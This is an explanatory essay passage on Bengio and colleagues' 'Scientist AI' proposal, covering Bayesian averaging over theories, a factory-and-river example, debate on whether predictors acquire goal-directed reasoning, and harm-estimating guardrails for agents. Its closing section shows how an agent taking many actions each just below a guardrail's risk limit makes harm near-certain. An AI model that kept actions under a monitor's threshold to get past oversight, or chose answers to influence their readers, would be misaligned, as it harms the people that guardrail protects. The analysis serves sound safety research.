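The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that explain it better. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory)

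Suppose the factory company asks whether a plan will poison the river. Under one theory of how the river behaves, which has a weight of 70%, the chance is 0.1%. Under another, which has a weight of 30%, the chance is 40%. The weighted average is about 12%, whereas a system that relied only on the theory with the higher weight would have estimated 0.1%.

Bengio and his colleagues claim this has two advantages. Given the data and the starting assumptions, every question has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. And since more computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct ones, the system should get safer as it gets more capable. Optimizing harder for a proxy score often has the opposite effect, and Gao and colleagues found that it eventually made answers worse. A commenter on Soares's post gave a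 related reason to trust systems that only predict. Their answers during training cannot change the data they are trained on, so it is hard to see why they would learn to influence events.

These advantages belong to an ideal that real systems can only approximate. No computer can consider every theory, and if training never produced the second theory of the river, the system would answer 0.1% without indicating any doubt. The ideal also doesn't specify how a trained network arrives at its answers. In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a system which predicts text about deep, goal-directed reasoning must acquire the abilities behind that reasoning. Christiano's distinction applies here, because working out what an agent would do is different from pursuing the agent's goal. But we would have to inspect the network, much as researchers did with Leela and the Sokoban agent, to tell which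 of these a trained predictor was doing.

Even a perfect Scientist AI wouldn't remove the danger described in the plan version of the argument. The company could ask it how much profit each of the 1,000 plans would make and choose the most profitable, which could still ruin the town. This is the same propose-and-select loop with a better evaluator. If the company also asked about the town, it would get an honest answer, which is a real improvement on a scoring model that reports only profit, but the company would still have to know what to ask.

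Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the chance is above a set limit. This partly answers the objection that companies will prefer agents, since they could keep their agents and add the guardrail. The limit needs care, though. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 for each action, and the factory's third system takes 50,000 actions that all fall just below it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

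1 − 0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The company could set a limit for the whole project instead. The guardrail would then have to predict the combined effects of thousands of purchases, contracts and conversations, which is as hard as judging the complete plan.
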